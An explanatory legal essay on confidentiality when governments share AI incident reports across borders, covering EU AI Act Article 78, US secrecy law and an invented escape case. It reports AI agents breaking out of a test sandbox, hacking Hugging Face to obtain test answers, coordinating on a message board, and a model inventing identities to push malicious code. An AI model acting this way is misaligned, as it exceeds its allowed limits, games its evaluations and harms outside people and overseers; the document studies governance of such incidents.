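# Confidentiality of AI incident information shared among governments across borders

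## How an AI incident report reaches a foreign government

AI incident information consists of reports, logs, analyses and correspondence about a failure, near miss or harmful act of an AI system. Companies that build AI models produce most of it, and some now have to send part of it to a government. That government may want to share it with others, since the same model usually runs in many countries and a flaw reported to one authority can harm people in another's jurisdiction. Companies tend to provide this information on the understanding that it will stay confidential, but confidentiality is mostly a matter of national law. Even if an official in Brussels promises secrecy under EU law, Australian law governs who may read a copy held by a government department in Canberra.

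The originating authority is the public body that first receives or produces the information. A receiving authority is a foreign body that gets a copy from the originating authority.

### What a report contains

How much there is to keep confidential depends on how much the law requires companies to report, and European Union law requires a lot. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act obliges companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk" (roughly, a risk of large-scale harm) to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the Act for these models. The Commission published a form for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025). The form follows a voluntary code of practice, which the Commission accepts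 as a way of showing compliance.

*Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a lawyers' guide from act legal, lists the contents of an incident report. The first report gives the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model involved, the available evidence, the company's response, and what the company thinks the authorities should do. The company also provides a root cause analysis, which includes the model's outputs, the inputs that led to them and the safeguards that failed, as well as any related patterns, such as data on near misses. A company has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. It then sends updates every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

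An incident file grows as follow-up reports are added, and the most sensitive material is likely to arrive late. An authority that forwards the first report abroad may be sending little more than a chronology, while the final report may explain how to break a system in enough detail for someone to do it.

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) points out that American state laws require incident reports to include little more than the date and a brief summary. Such short reports make it harder to learn from incidents, as the paper argues, but they also contain less information that could leak.

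### Who holds it, and who can demand it

The developer holds the most information about an incident because it has the complete logs, the internal messages and the model itself. The victim has its own records, and outside investigators may have copies of some of the developer's records. Other developers can hold some information too. Six large companies share safety information under a voluntary agreement that members of their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, signed in March 2025.

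The government bodies involved include safety or security institutes, which test models and study their risks; regulators, which enforce rules; and cyber agencies, which want to know about software flaws so they can warn others who run the same software. The police may also have a file on the incident.

An institute and a regulator can obtain the same documents in different ways. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, describes its security work with Anthropic and OpenAI as "ongoing voluntary collaborations". Developers let AISI test models with some safety filters switched off, which few outsiders can do, but they can withdraw that access. The EU AI Office was in a similar position before 2 August 2026, because it could only engage with companies informally. Since that date, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power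 Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the Office can require technical documentation and other information, and a company that gives incomplete or misleading answers faces a fine. It can also obtain access to models for evaluation and order corrective measures. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law-firm blog WSGR Data Advisor (2026).

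This difference affects what each body stands to lose from a leak. A regulator can still demand information from companies after one of its confidential files appears in a newspaper, whereas an institute may find that companies no longer respond to it. A leak can still hurt the regulator, because a company can answer a formal demand slowly and say as little as its lawyers allow.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes incident reporting, a one-way formal notice to an authority after a defined event, from information sharing, which is continuous, mutual and based on trust. The Forum argues that sharing quickly loses its value once participants fear that it will lead to penalties or lawsuits, or help their competitors. Its members have an obvious interest in making this argument, but it is plausible.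 When one government forwards a company's report to another, the formal notice becomes information shared between states, and the company may have no say in the matter.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In the summer of 2026, governments had a good deal of AI incident information to share. On 16 July, Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers publish AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. It had already reported the breach to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that the agents were its own.

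OpenAI had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful, unreleased model on offensive cybersecurity tasks. Arnold and Llerena write that the researchers had turned off the filters that normally block high-risk cyber activity and had confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated environment with no internet access. The agents found a previously unknown software flaw and used it to get out. They then hacked Hugging Face to get the test answers. Mission Local (2026), citing an outside investigation, reports that about 1,200 agents found a message board where they left notes for one another, and that 700 joined the attack.

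On 31 July a European Commission official told reporters that OpenAI and Anthropic had informed the Commission of their incidents "bilaterally before they become public" (Foo, 2026). Anthropic had just disclosed that its own models had broken into three companies. The Commission therefore held, for a time, non-public information about failures at two American companies. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that the AI Office found the companies' voluntary documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information. In its first such requests, the Office asks, among other things, whether models run in environments that they cannot break out of.

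In California, OpenAI's home state, an official of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the same hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, the state's AI safety law, which gives developers 15 days to report incidents that do. The reason is the law's definition of a "critical safety incident", which Arnold and Llerena analyse. It has four categories, and three of them require actual harm, starting at bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls, but only outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, and only if the episode shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face break-in may meet some of those conditions, but it is hard to argue that it meets all of them. New York and Illinois have laws with essentially the same definition, which take effect at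 the start of 2027, and no federal law clearly requires a report (Fischer and Presta, 2026, *AI Goes Off Script*). OpenAI has since asked California to widen its law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

Commentators disagree about whether EU law required OpenAI to report the incident, so the notification alone doesn't show that it had to. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the incident was reportable. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, thinks it probably was not, because Article 2(8) of the Act exempts testing before a model reaches the market. Fischer and Presta raise a different doubt. They note that the Act defines a serious incident as one involving death or injury, disrupted infrastructure, violated rights or serious damage to property, and that the Commission's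 guidance that cybersecurity breaches also count is not binding.

Nobody has settled when the Act requires a company to report an incident, so what reaches Brussels depends partly on how each company reads it. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face hack but filed no formal report when its agents targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, a Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, 2026). Independent researchers revealed the RubyGems incident. The uncertainty about the duty to report may also affect confidentiality, since a law can protect information that a company volunteers differently from information that it had to hand over.

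As a result, a regulator in Brussels had a notification about a Californian company's failure, while California's own emergency office had no mandatory report. Arnold and Llerena conclude that the AI Office will receive information useful to public safety in the United States, and that the US government should want an arrangement for getting it. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, adds that the EU's rules do not require developers to routinely share what they learn with the rest of the industry. Governments may therefore have to pass on those lessons themselves.

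Many people want to read the files that regulators hold. Mission Local reports that the outside investigators OpenAI let in agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked or how well it had handled the incident, and that their review covered only 18 days. A regulator's file may therefore be the only record outside the company of what OpenAI knew and when. California's attorney general has opened an investigation, and members of Congress have demanded key records with little success.

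### The UK institute's own incident

In the Hugging Face case, information passed from companies to governments. In another case later that month, it passed in the opposite direction. On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed data leaving one of its testing systems through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute had run a cybersecurity challenge 122 times across seven models, and in 10 of those runs an agent had acted against real people and organisations on the open internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

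In the most serious sequence, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities, and used them to press a maintainer to approve the change, but the maintainer refused. AISI shut down the runs within about an hour of the alert, and its investigation has found no resulting real-world harm. AISI told GitHub, where most of this happened, before publishing its account in early August.

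AISI had deliberately switched on internet access and was testing without the developers' cyber filters to measure the most the models could do, so this was not an escape.

The case raises unusual confidentiality questions because no company reported the incident. A government body was the first to hold the facts about two foreign companies' models, and its logs were a government department's documents from the start. The logs probably contain confidential information belonging to several parties. Some of the content is AISI's own work, some may show how the models behave in a configuration not sold to customers, and some concerns members of the public whom an agent tried to trick.

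The file also covers AISI's own mistakes. The institute says it had not built monitoring to watch the test as it ran, gave some agents a wrongly configured task, and was too slow to reconsider open internet access as models became more capable. AISI published all this voluntarily. Another authority might not, and a rule that lets it keep a company's failure secret can easily let it keep its own failure secret too.

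### An invented report

The following case is invented, and its facts stay the same throughout.

A developer in the United States is testing an unreleased model when one of its agents escapes the sandbox through a previously unknown flaw in a widely used file-transfer program. The agent spends eleven hours on a hosting company's servers before staff cut it off. Nobody is hurt. No American law clearly requires the developer to report this, but it does business in Europe and decides to tell the European AI Office. It sends a first report on the fourth day, with every page marked confidential, and the Office agrees in writing to treat the report as confidential. The developer sends a root cause analysis some weeks later, and the Office's staff write their own assessment.

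The Office then sends a copy of the whole file to a federal agency in the United States, which therefore learns about an American company's failure from Brussels. It also sends copies to AISI in the United Kingdom and to a government department in Australia, where, in a real incident, an OpenAI agent breached a Medicare statistics portal.

The file has four parts:

- The factual timeline gives the hours, what the agent did, when staff noticed and whom they told.
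- The technical cause and exploit details identify the flaw and the steps that the agent took to use it. The maker of the file-transfer program has not fixed the flaw yet, so a reader with some skill could repeat the attack.
- The commercial secrets cover how the developer trained the unreleased model and how its internal monitoring works.
- The authority's own analysis is the Office's view of whether the safeguards were adequate and whether a fine would survive a challenge in court. The developer has never seen it.

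These parts need different protection. Publishing the timeline would mostly embarrass the developer. The exploit details are dangerous now but will be much less so once users have installed a fix. The commercial secrets could stay valuable for years. The Office is responsible for protecting its analysis, which the developer's lawyers would have the most interest in reading.

Four governments or their agencies now hold the file, counting the EU as one, and a copy can become public in five ways:

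- Records request: a journalist asks the American agency for everything it has on the incident, and the agency must release whatever no exemption (a legal ground for refusal) covers.
- Court order: the hosting company sues the developer and asks a judge to order production of the file, a step open in principle to the plaintiff in the real suit that Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, describes.
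- Parliamentary order: the Australian Senate orders the government to produce the file, and senators publish it.
- Reuse by another agency: AISI passes its copy to a British enforcement body, which quotes it in a public case against the developer.
- Leak: an official, a contractor or a hacker gives the file to a newspaper.

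## The kinds of legal confidentiality, and whom each one binds

The AI Office agreed to treat the developer's report as confidential, which could mean several things in law. Some rules bar officials from disclosing a report, some let an agency refuse a journalist's request for it, some keep it out of a trial, and some limit how the agency itself may use it. Most rules do only one of these things, so a report can be well protected from journalists' requests even if nothing prevents a judge from ordering its disclosure.

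### Seven kinds of protection

An official's duty of secrecy forbids people who work for the state to reveal what they learn in their jobs, usually under threat of dismissal or prosecution. It binds only those people, and it often has exceptions. At the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, a statute made it a crime for staff to publish the Commission's information without authority "unless directed by a court". Some secrecy offences also require harm. Section 6 of the UK's Official Secrets Act covers information that Britain has given another state in confidence, but only where the disclosure is "damaging". *The Chagossian Wikileaks cable judgment* (UK Human Rights Blog, 2013) reports that an English court held that further disclosure of a leaked American embassy cable could do no damage because two newspapers had already printed it.

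An exemption from a public-records law lets an agency refuse requests for a record, but under many such laws the agency can still choose to publish it. California's SB 53 exempts reports of critical safety incidents from the state's Public Records Act, according to the text on the legal database Counsel Stack. The same section does not keep those reports out of court or stop the state from using them against the developers who sent them.

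In court proceedings, a privilege lets its holder withhold material from the court or an opposing party. A text in the Commonwealth iLibrary contrasts the privilege between lawyer and client, which belongs to a person who can waive it, with Crown privilege, which a government exercises on behalf of the public when the public interest requires secrecy. A developer that hopes Crown privilege will protect its information depends largely on a government to raise it. People can seek the same document through a public-records request or through court procedure, so a law has to block both routes to keep it confidential. In *Baldrige v. Shapiro* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the confidentiality provisions of the Census Act kept address lists from people using either route.

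Security classification is a government's formal decision that disclosure would harm national security or foreign relations. Each government decides for itself, even when the document came from abroad. In 1994 the British Home Office sent the United States a letter, in confidence, about the extradition of two people. A lawyer requested it under the U.S. Freedom of Information Act, and the State Department classified it only after the Home Office objected to its release, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press. A federal appeals court refused to defer to the Department's view of the harm and ordered disclosure. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Supreme Court Vacates Exemption 1 Decision* reports that the Supreme Court agreed to hear the case but then vacated the ruling because Britain had dropped its request for confidentiality. The ruling has no force as precedent, but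 it shows that a judge can reject a government's grounds for classification.

A contractual duty of confidence binds the parties who agreed to it. The Australian department would not be a party to a non-disclosure agreement between the developer and the AI Office. Even between the parties, a court can allow disclosure despite the duty. In *John Forster Emmott v. Michael Wilson & Partners Limited* (2008), the Court of Appeal of England and Wales considered orders in which a judge had authorised the disclosure of documents from a confidential arbitration (a private alternative to a trial) for use in court cases in New South Wales and the British Virgin Islands.

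A use limitation restricts the purposes for which an authority may use information. India has proposed one for AI in guidelines that, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), describe a national AI incident database to which people can report without the threat of a penalty. Such a rule may do a lot to encourage reporting, but it doesn't determine who can read the reports.

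Under originator control, a recipient may not disclose information without the consent of whoever supplied it. The rule comes largely from intelligence work, where officials call it the third party rule or the control principle. The German Federal Constitutional Court, in its *Judgment of the First Senate of 19 May 2020*, described it as an administrative practice that is "not legally binding", although the German government remains bound by assurances it has given. Cybersecurity teams use a similar system, the Traffic Light Protocol, whose colour labels tell recipients how widely they may share information. WaTech, Washington state's technology agency, specifies in its *Traffic Light Protocol* standard that the labels are for communications and do not classify data. In *Doubling Down on Trusted Partnerships*, Coker (2024) announced as National Cyber Director that the US government follows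 the labels on information people volunteer "when not in conflict with existing law or policy". The Freedom of Information Act is existing law, so a red label on the AI Office's file would not excuse the American agency from answering a request under it.

The sanction for breaking originator control is mostly diplomatic. In February 2010 the English Court of Appeal ruled that the British government should publish seven paragraphs of CIA information about the treatment of Binyam Mohamed, a British resident whom the United States had detained. The paragraphs came out despite American objections. A White House spokesman said the US was "deeply disappointed", but another official said the ruling would not provoke a broad review of intelligence cooperation, according to Global Issues' *The Seven Paragraphs that Shook US-UK Ties* (2010). Common Dreams' *Binyam Mohamed torture evidence must be revealed,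 judges rule* (2010) reports the British government's argument that the judgment had upheld originator control, because the court had ordered publication "in the light of disclosures in the US court".

### The American copy under four questions

The table gives the usual answers, assuming that the American agency's copy of the hypothetical file has only one of these protections at a time. Some statutes differ.

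| Protection | May an official publish it? | Must the agency release it on request? | Must the agency produce it to a court? | May the agency use it to punish the developer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official's duty of secrecy | No | Yes, unless the records law treats the duty as an exemption | Usually, if the court orders it | Yes |
| Exemption from a records law | Often, if the agency chooses to | No | Yes | Yes |
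| Privilege | Yes, unless another rule forbids it | Yes, unless the records law also recognises the privilege | No, unless the holder waives it | Yes, but not as evidence where the privilege applies |
| Security classification | No | No, if the classification is valid | Rarely, though a judge may examine the government's objection | Yes, but proving the case in public is hard |
| Contractual duty of confidence | Not without breaking the contract | Yes, unless an exemption applies | Yes | Yes, unless the contract forbids it |
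| Use limitation (learning only) | Only for the permitted purpose | Yes, unless an exemption applies | Usually | No |
| Originator control | Not without the AI Office's consent | Yes, unless an exemption applies | Usually, though a judge may weigh the Office's objection | Yes, unless the terms also limit use |

No row has a "no" in every column, which is what the developer would like. For example, if the agency has only an exemption, it can refuse the journalist's request but may still have to give the same pages to the hosting company's lawyers.

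A legislature can combine protections, as Congress has done for the cyber incident reports that companies send to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The U.S. Code's *Information shared with or provided to the Federal Government* lists the purposes for which federal agencies may use a report. It exempts reports from federal, state and local records laws and keeps them out of evidence and discovery (the process by which parties to a lawsuit obtain documents). It also bars governments from regulating a company based on information obtained solely through its report, unless the government accepts the same report under its own reporting rules.

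Even this statute has gaps that matter for the invented case. The protection in court covers only the report and records created solely to prepare it, so the developer's original logs stay open to discovery. The ban on use in proceedings applies only to authorities in the United States, so a British court could ignore it. The statute protects reports that companies themselves submit to the agency, so a copy that arrives from Brussels probably falls outside it.

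### Why a promise made in Brussels can fail elsewhere

The difficulty with sharing a report across borders comes down to a short argument:

1. Whether a holder must disclose a document depends on the law of the place where someone seeks disclosure.
2. A receiving authority is subject to its own country's law.
3. A promise by a foreign authority, or by an agency without legislative power, cannot change that law.
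4. So a report is only as safe as its least protected copy.

The second premise is nearly a truism, and most of the dispute is about the third. The clearest support for the third is a purely domestic case, the U.S. Supreme Court's *St. Regis Paper Co. v. United States* (1961). While investigating the paper company, the FTC demanded the company's own copies of reports it had filed with the Census Bureau. The Bureau's form was marked "Confidential" and stated that nobody could use the report for "taxation, investigation or regulation". A presidential proclamation had given a similar assurance. The Court still held that the company had to hand over its copies, because the secrecy statute bound only the officials who received the reports, and neither the form nor the proclamation could extend it.

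Another appeals court had ruled the opposite way a year earlier, reasoning that the United States "has given its word and should be permitted to keep it". That outcome seems fairer, but it took legislation to secure it, and Congress overturned the Supreme Court's decision in 1962, according to Anderson and Seltzer (2005). The current statute, *13 USC 9*, forbids other agencies to demand the copies that businesses keep. A letter from the AI Office is unlikely to change American law now, since a president's assurance could not do so in 1961.

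Some treaties bind courts, which is the most obvious challenge to the third premise. The Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations makes the archives of a diplomatic mission "inviolable", and Allen & Overy's *The inviolability of diplomatic mission documents* explains that this rule is part of English law because Parliament enacted it in the Diplomatic Privileges Act 1964. In some other countries, a treaty can take effect in court without a separate statute. The premise still holds in a narrower form, which is that a promise between states changes what a court must do only when domestic law gives it that effect. Domestic law would not normally give that effect to an informal exchange of letters between two AI regulators.

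Domestic law can also give weight to a promise that falls short of a treaty, though not necessarily against every public body. The German government once refused to give information to a parliamentary committee of inquiry because it had assured the United States that it would not pass the information on, and the German Federal Constitutional Court accepts that the government can invoke such assurances. In the 2020 judgment, however, the Court required that the independent bodies overseeing Germany's foreign intelligence service have access to what foreign services supply, and told the government to change its agreements to allow this.

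Comity, the respect that a court gives to another state's laws and interests, works in a similar way. A judge may weigh the AI Office's objection before ordering disclosure, and a strong objection could decide a close case. But the judge's own law governs that decision, and the developer cannot know the result when it files its report.

Immunity is the last possible protection against disclosure. A foreign government's immunity may stop an American court from ordering it to hand over its own copy, but it does not cover the copy in the American agency's files. Protection can depend on who holds the document, as it did in the UK Supreme Court's *R (on the application of Bancoult No 3)* (2018), the later stage of the dispute over the embassy cable. The American embassy in London had sent the cable to Washington and elsewhere, and someone leaked it. The court held unanimously that the cable was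 admissible as evidence. The State Department's copy was not part of the London embassy's archive, and the leaked text had probably come from the Department or another addressee.

However, Lord Sumption wrote that a mission can keep control of a document by setting terms when sharing it with another government body, and Lady Hale thought that confidentiality markings could count as such terms. A lawyer could try to use the two judges' remarks to argue for a form of originator control that courts would enforce. This would be an ambitious argument for the AI Office, which is a regulator and not a diplomatic mission.

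### Counting the copies

Even with the third premise narrowed in this way, the conclusion holds for most shared reports. After Sweden joined the EU, the Swedish Journalists' Union asked 46 Swedish authorities for 20 Council of the EU documents about setting up Europol, the European police office. It obtained 18, with some passages deleted. It then asked the Council for the same 20 and received two, and later two more, according to the Court of First Instance's *Judgment in Case T-174/95* (1998). The Swedish authorities had applied Swedish law to their own copies, so the releases were not leaks.

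The problem can also arise within one country. SB 53 lets California's attorney general or emergency office send an incident report to the federal government. The law exempts the report from California's records law, but a request to the federal agency falls under a different statute.

The risk of exposure depends on how many copies of a file exist as well as how weakly any one is protected. To take invented figures, suppose ten authorities hold the same file and each independently has a 3% chance of exposing it in a given year. The chance that all ten keep it secret that year is 0.97^10, or about 74%, so the chance of at least one exposure is about 26%, almost nine times the risk from any single copy. Describing a file as "only as safe as its least protected copy" is therefore a little optimistic, because every further copy adds some risk.

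One weak recipient can still account for most of the risk. If nine authorities each have a 1% chance of disclosing the information and a tenth has a 15% chance, the chance that at least one discloses it is about 22%. Without the tenth, it falls to about 9%.

The recipients are unlikely to be independent. One journalist may send the same request to all ten, or all ten may store the file on software with the same flaw. If each authority's chance of exposing the file stays at 3% a year, the chance that at least one does could be anywhere from 3%, if the same event exposes every copy, to 30%, if no two exposures fall in the same year. Shared causes bring it below the 26% expected for independent recipients. They can also raise each authority's chance above 3%, since a well-publicised lawsuit would send reporters to every recipient in the same month.

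Disclosure in one country also weakens the legal protection of copies held elsewhere. In the embassy cable litigation, once newspapers had published the cable, further disclosure no longer caused the "damage" required for the secrecy offence, and the cable lost its inviolability as a diplomatic document. In Binyam Mohamed's case, disclosures in an American court helped bring about the disclosure of a British file. If two agencies release the same document with different passages blacked out, readers may be able to reconstruct nearly the whole text.

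All of this assumes that every recipient holds the same file, but the AI Office can send different versions to different recipients. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on reporting security incidents that involve AI agents, suggests giving different levels of detail to the public, to people who need to reproduce the incident, and to courts. If the Australian department received only the timeline, a records request there could not reveal how to repeat the attack.

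## When an authority may send an incident report abroad

The AI Office sent copies of the invented file to the American agency, the Australian department and AISI. To do that lawfully, it needed a legal gateway, a rule that permits an authority to disclose protected information to a foreign body. Without one, an official who emails a file to a colleague in another government may breach the duty of secrecy.

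### What the AI Office must keep confidential

The EU AI Act's *Article 78* contains both the duty of confidentiality and the gateway. Paragraph 1 requires the Commission, national authorities and everyone else who helps to apply the Act to respect the confidentiality of information that they obtain in their work. They must protect, in particular:

- trade secrets, source code and other confidential business information
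- inspections, investigations and audits
- public and national security
- criminal and administrative proceedings
- classified information.

The confidentiality duty covers any information the Office obtains in carrying out its tasks, whether or not the company had to supply it. The developer in the hypothetical case can therefore claim protection without first establishing whether the Act required it to report.

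The Office's own analysis fits this wording less well, because the Office wrote it and did not "obtain" it. But most of the analysis probably still falls under paragraph 1, because it draws on the developer's data and releasing it could damage an investigation.

Paragraph 2 requires authorities to request only the data they strictly need, to secure it, and to delete it once they no longer need it. EU law does not impose these duties on an Australian department. If the Office wants the department to delete its copy of a report eventually, it must get the department to agree to this before sending the report.

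Oxford Law Blogs (2025) criticises the Act for not distinguishing publication from confidential disclosure to a regulator, which carries much less risk for a company. The criticism is fair for paragraph 1, which imposes a single duty for both. But paragraph 5 treats foreign regulators differently from the public. Without paragraph 5, an official could reasonably conclude that no confidential report may leave the EU.

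### Which EU duties already apply

Article 78 and the chapter on general-purpose models, which includes the duty to report serious incidents, have applied since 2 August 2025. Enforcement began a year later, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). So when OpenAI told the Commission about the Hugging Face break-in in July 2026, the Office already owed the company confidentiality but could not yet fine it. Companies have until 2 August 2027 to make models that were on the market before August 2025 comply with the Act, according to the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*.

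A separate duty, in Article 73, concerns "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that authorities use in policing or border control. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the main rules for these systems to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). The August 2026 starting date in the European Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 is therefore misleading. The article will have little to apply to until the postponed rules start, so for the next year most mandatory reports in the EU will concern general-purpose models.

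### Sharing within the EU

More than one European authority may hold a report, because Article 55, as quoted by act legal, requires developers to report to the AI Office "and, as appropriate, to national competent authorities". Article 78(3) governs the information these authorities exchange in confidence, and it protects the sender less than one might expect.

Article 78(3) of the EU AI Act requires an authority to consult both the national authority that supplied information and the organisation using the AI system before disclosing that information. The requirement appears to apply only when police, border, immigration or asylum authorities use certain high-risk systems and disclosure would endanger public and national security. An AI system's escape during a laboratory test would not normally meet these conditions. The wording is ambiguous, however, and a lawyer could argue that the conditions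 limit only the duty to consult the organisation using the system, in which case the national authority would always have to be consulted.

Even on that wider reading, the national authority can only give its opinion. The Commission's proposal for the *Cyber Resilience Act* (2022), a law on the security of digital products, would have required the authority's "prior agreement", which is much closer to originator control. Paragraph 3 also mentions only national authorities as originators. If the AI Office passes the developer's report to a regulator in one member state, the paragraph does not oblige that regulator to consult the Office before disclosing it.

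### The gateway in paragraph 5

Paragraph 5 allows the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with countries outside the EU on four conditions:

1. The exchange is necessary.
2. It complies with the relevant provisions of international and trade agreements.
3. The recipient is a "regulatory authority" of the other country.
4. The EU side has concluded a confidentiality arrangement "guaranteeing an adequate level of confidentiality".

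The paragraph permits sharing but does not require it, so a foreign authority cannot use it to demand a report. It does not require anyone to ask the developer or even inform it. Member states have the same power as the Commission, so a national regulator with its own arrangement might be able to send a report to a country with which the Commission has no arrangement.

The Act does not define "adequate". On a lenient reading, a written promise from the foreign authority would be enough. The word "guaranteeing" counts against this, because an agency cannot guarantee confidentiality that its own country's courts and records law can override. On a stricter reading, the Office would also have to examine the recipient's law, including whether an exemption covers the file, who could compel the recipient to produce it, whether the recipient may pass it on, and what happens to an official who leaks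 it.

EU data protection law suggests an even stricter standard. In *Schrems* (2015), a case about sending personal data to the United States, the EU's Court of Justice interpreted an "adequate level of protection" as one "essentially equivalent" to the EU's own. If that standard applied to incident reports, the Office could send them only to countries whose secrecy rules closely matched the EU's. But the Court relied heavily on the fundamental right to data protection, and a company's claim to keep its training methods secret is weaker. The middle reading seems the most likely to survive in court, since it gives "guaranteeing" some meaning without requiring foreign law to match the EU's.

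The condition in paragraph 5 protects a report's confidentiality but does not limit how the receiving authority uses it. The Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal notes, but an American prosecutor who lawfully receives it can draw a different conclusion. Paragraph 5 does little for a developer that worries more about foreign penalties than about publicity, unless the arrangement also limits how the report is used.

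Article 78 doesn't specify who decides whether protection is adequate. For personal data, the Commission publishes a formal decision about each country, which the Court can annul. For incident reports, the decision seems to fall to whichever body concludes the arrangement. That might be the Commission or any of 27 governments, and they could disagree about the same country.

A developer could ask a court to review the decision to transfer its report, but only if it knew about the transfer. It could cite EU competition law to argue that it should be told. In *AKZO Chemie v Commission* (1986), the Court of Justice held that the Commission must hear a company before handing its business secrets to a complainant, and give it time to go to court first. The Commission could reply that the complainant in that case was a business rival, and that a foreign regulator with its own secrecy duties poses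 less of a threat.

### Institutes that are not regulators

Requiring the recipient to be a "regulatory authority" could exclude some of the bodies that most want incident reports. AISI, for example, cannot order a company to do anything. *Looking ahead* (2025), an Oxford paper on cooperation between AISI and the AI Office, treats incident reporting as a good subject for regular communication between the two. It also advises them to remember that AISI deals with companies' proprietary information, while the Office is a regulator.

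AISI does not qualify on the ordinary meaning of the words. The Cyber Resilience Act proposal supports this reading, because its equivalent paragraph allowed exchange with "relevant authorities", which would easily include a testing institute, while the AI Act uses a narrower term. However, the AI Act's drafters may not have been thinking about institutes.

The best argument for including AISI is that it does work that the AI Office does as a regulator, such as evaluating dangerous models. A court that considered the gateway's purpose might accept this argument. The European Commission's *Recital 167*, the Act's explanatory text on confidentiality, gives it little support because it describes the aim as "trustful and constructive cooperation" between authorities at EU and national level and does not mention foreign bodies.

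The Office could get round this problem by sending the report to a British regulator, which would then give it to AISI. The arrangement would have to permit this onward transfer, which would also create another copy of the report. The Australian department in the invented case may face the same problem, depending on whether it regulates anything relevant.

An international organisation would have even more trouble qualifying, because it would not be an authority of a third country. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Finland and Norway have led an initiative, signed by 20 other countries and backed by the EU, for an international body to monitor AI safety. Paragraph 5 would not let the Office send such a body a confidential report, so the EU would need another legal basis, such as a treaty.

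### No announced arrangement so far

As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have announced any AI arrangement under paragraph 5. The closest candidate is an administrative arrangement with Singapore, signed in November 2024, about nine months before Article 78 began to apply. It covers information exchange, joint testing and research between the AI Office and Singapore's AI Safety Institute. The summary in Connected Automated Driving's *EU and Singapore strengthen cooperation on AI safety* (2024) mentions no confidentiality terms, but the arrangement may contain suitable ones, or the parties may have added some since.

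The UK and the EU plan to launch a "digital partnership" in 2027 that could cover AI safety, but they have not settled how it will work (Shepherd, 2026, *UK-EU ‘digital partnership’ proposals welcomed by industry stakeholders*). European politicians seem to want to share more information. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, has warned that incidents like the Hugging Face break-in often cross borders and are likely to recur (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

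Without an arrangement, the Office would struggle to justify sending the whole invented file to any of its three recipients. It could still send facts the developer had already published, since these are no longer confidential. It could probably also warn foreign governments about the flaw in the file-transfer program, because paragraph 4 preserves the authorities' existing rights and duties to exchange information and issue warnings, "including in the context of cross-border cooperation". Reading paragraph 4 as a general permission to send reports abroad would leave paragraph 5 and its conditions without a purpose. A short warning that names the program and explains how users can protect themselves is easier to defend, and it need not contain any of the developer's secrets.

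If the Office sent the file without a valid gateway, the developer might have a claim against the Commission. The claim would not retrieve the copies or exempt them from the recipients' own records laws.

### The United States

The United States has no general equivalent of paragraph 5 for AI incident reports. The main federal obstacle to sending one abroad is the Trade Secrets Act, section 1905 of the U.S. Code's *Title 18 Crimes and Criminal Procedure*. A federal employee commits a crime by disclosing, "to any extent not authorized by law", information that they receive through their work and that concerns a company's trade secrets, processes, operations or style of work. An account of how a developer tests its models could easily concern its "operations", even if it reveals no trade secrets.

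The Act would also apply to the copy from Brussels, because it covers information that comes to officials in the course of their duties, whoever sent it. The American agency would need its own legal authority to forward the file to Canada, even if the AI Office approved.

The main difficulty is determining what counts as disclosure "authorized by law" under the Trade Secrets Act. A statute that permits exchange with foreign agencies would count, and Congress has passed such statutes for some other fields, including securities. An agency's own regulation may not, because the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979) that a regulation can authorise disclosure under the Act only if it is based on a power that Congress granted. By that standard, an exchange of letters between an American agency and a foreign institute would probably not authorise disclosure by itself.

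An official who relied on such letters would still be unlikely to be convicted, even if the transfer lacked a proper legal basis. According to the US Department of Justice's *Protection Of Government Property*, an archived manual for prosecutors, the government must prove that the official knew the information was confidential, meaning that agency policy, a regulation or a law forbade its disclosure. This would be hard to prove if the agency's policy allowed the exchange.

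*Chrysler* also established that the Act gives companies no right to sue, although they can ask a court under general administrative law to review an agency's decision to disclose. Court review is useful before a transfer but much less so afterwards.

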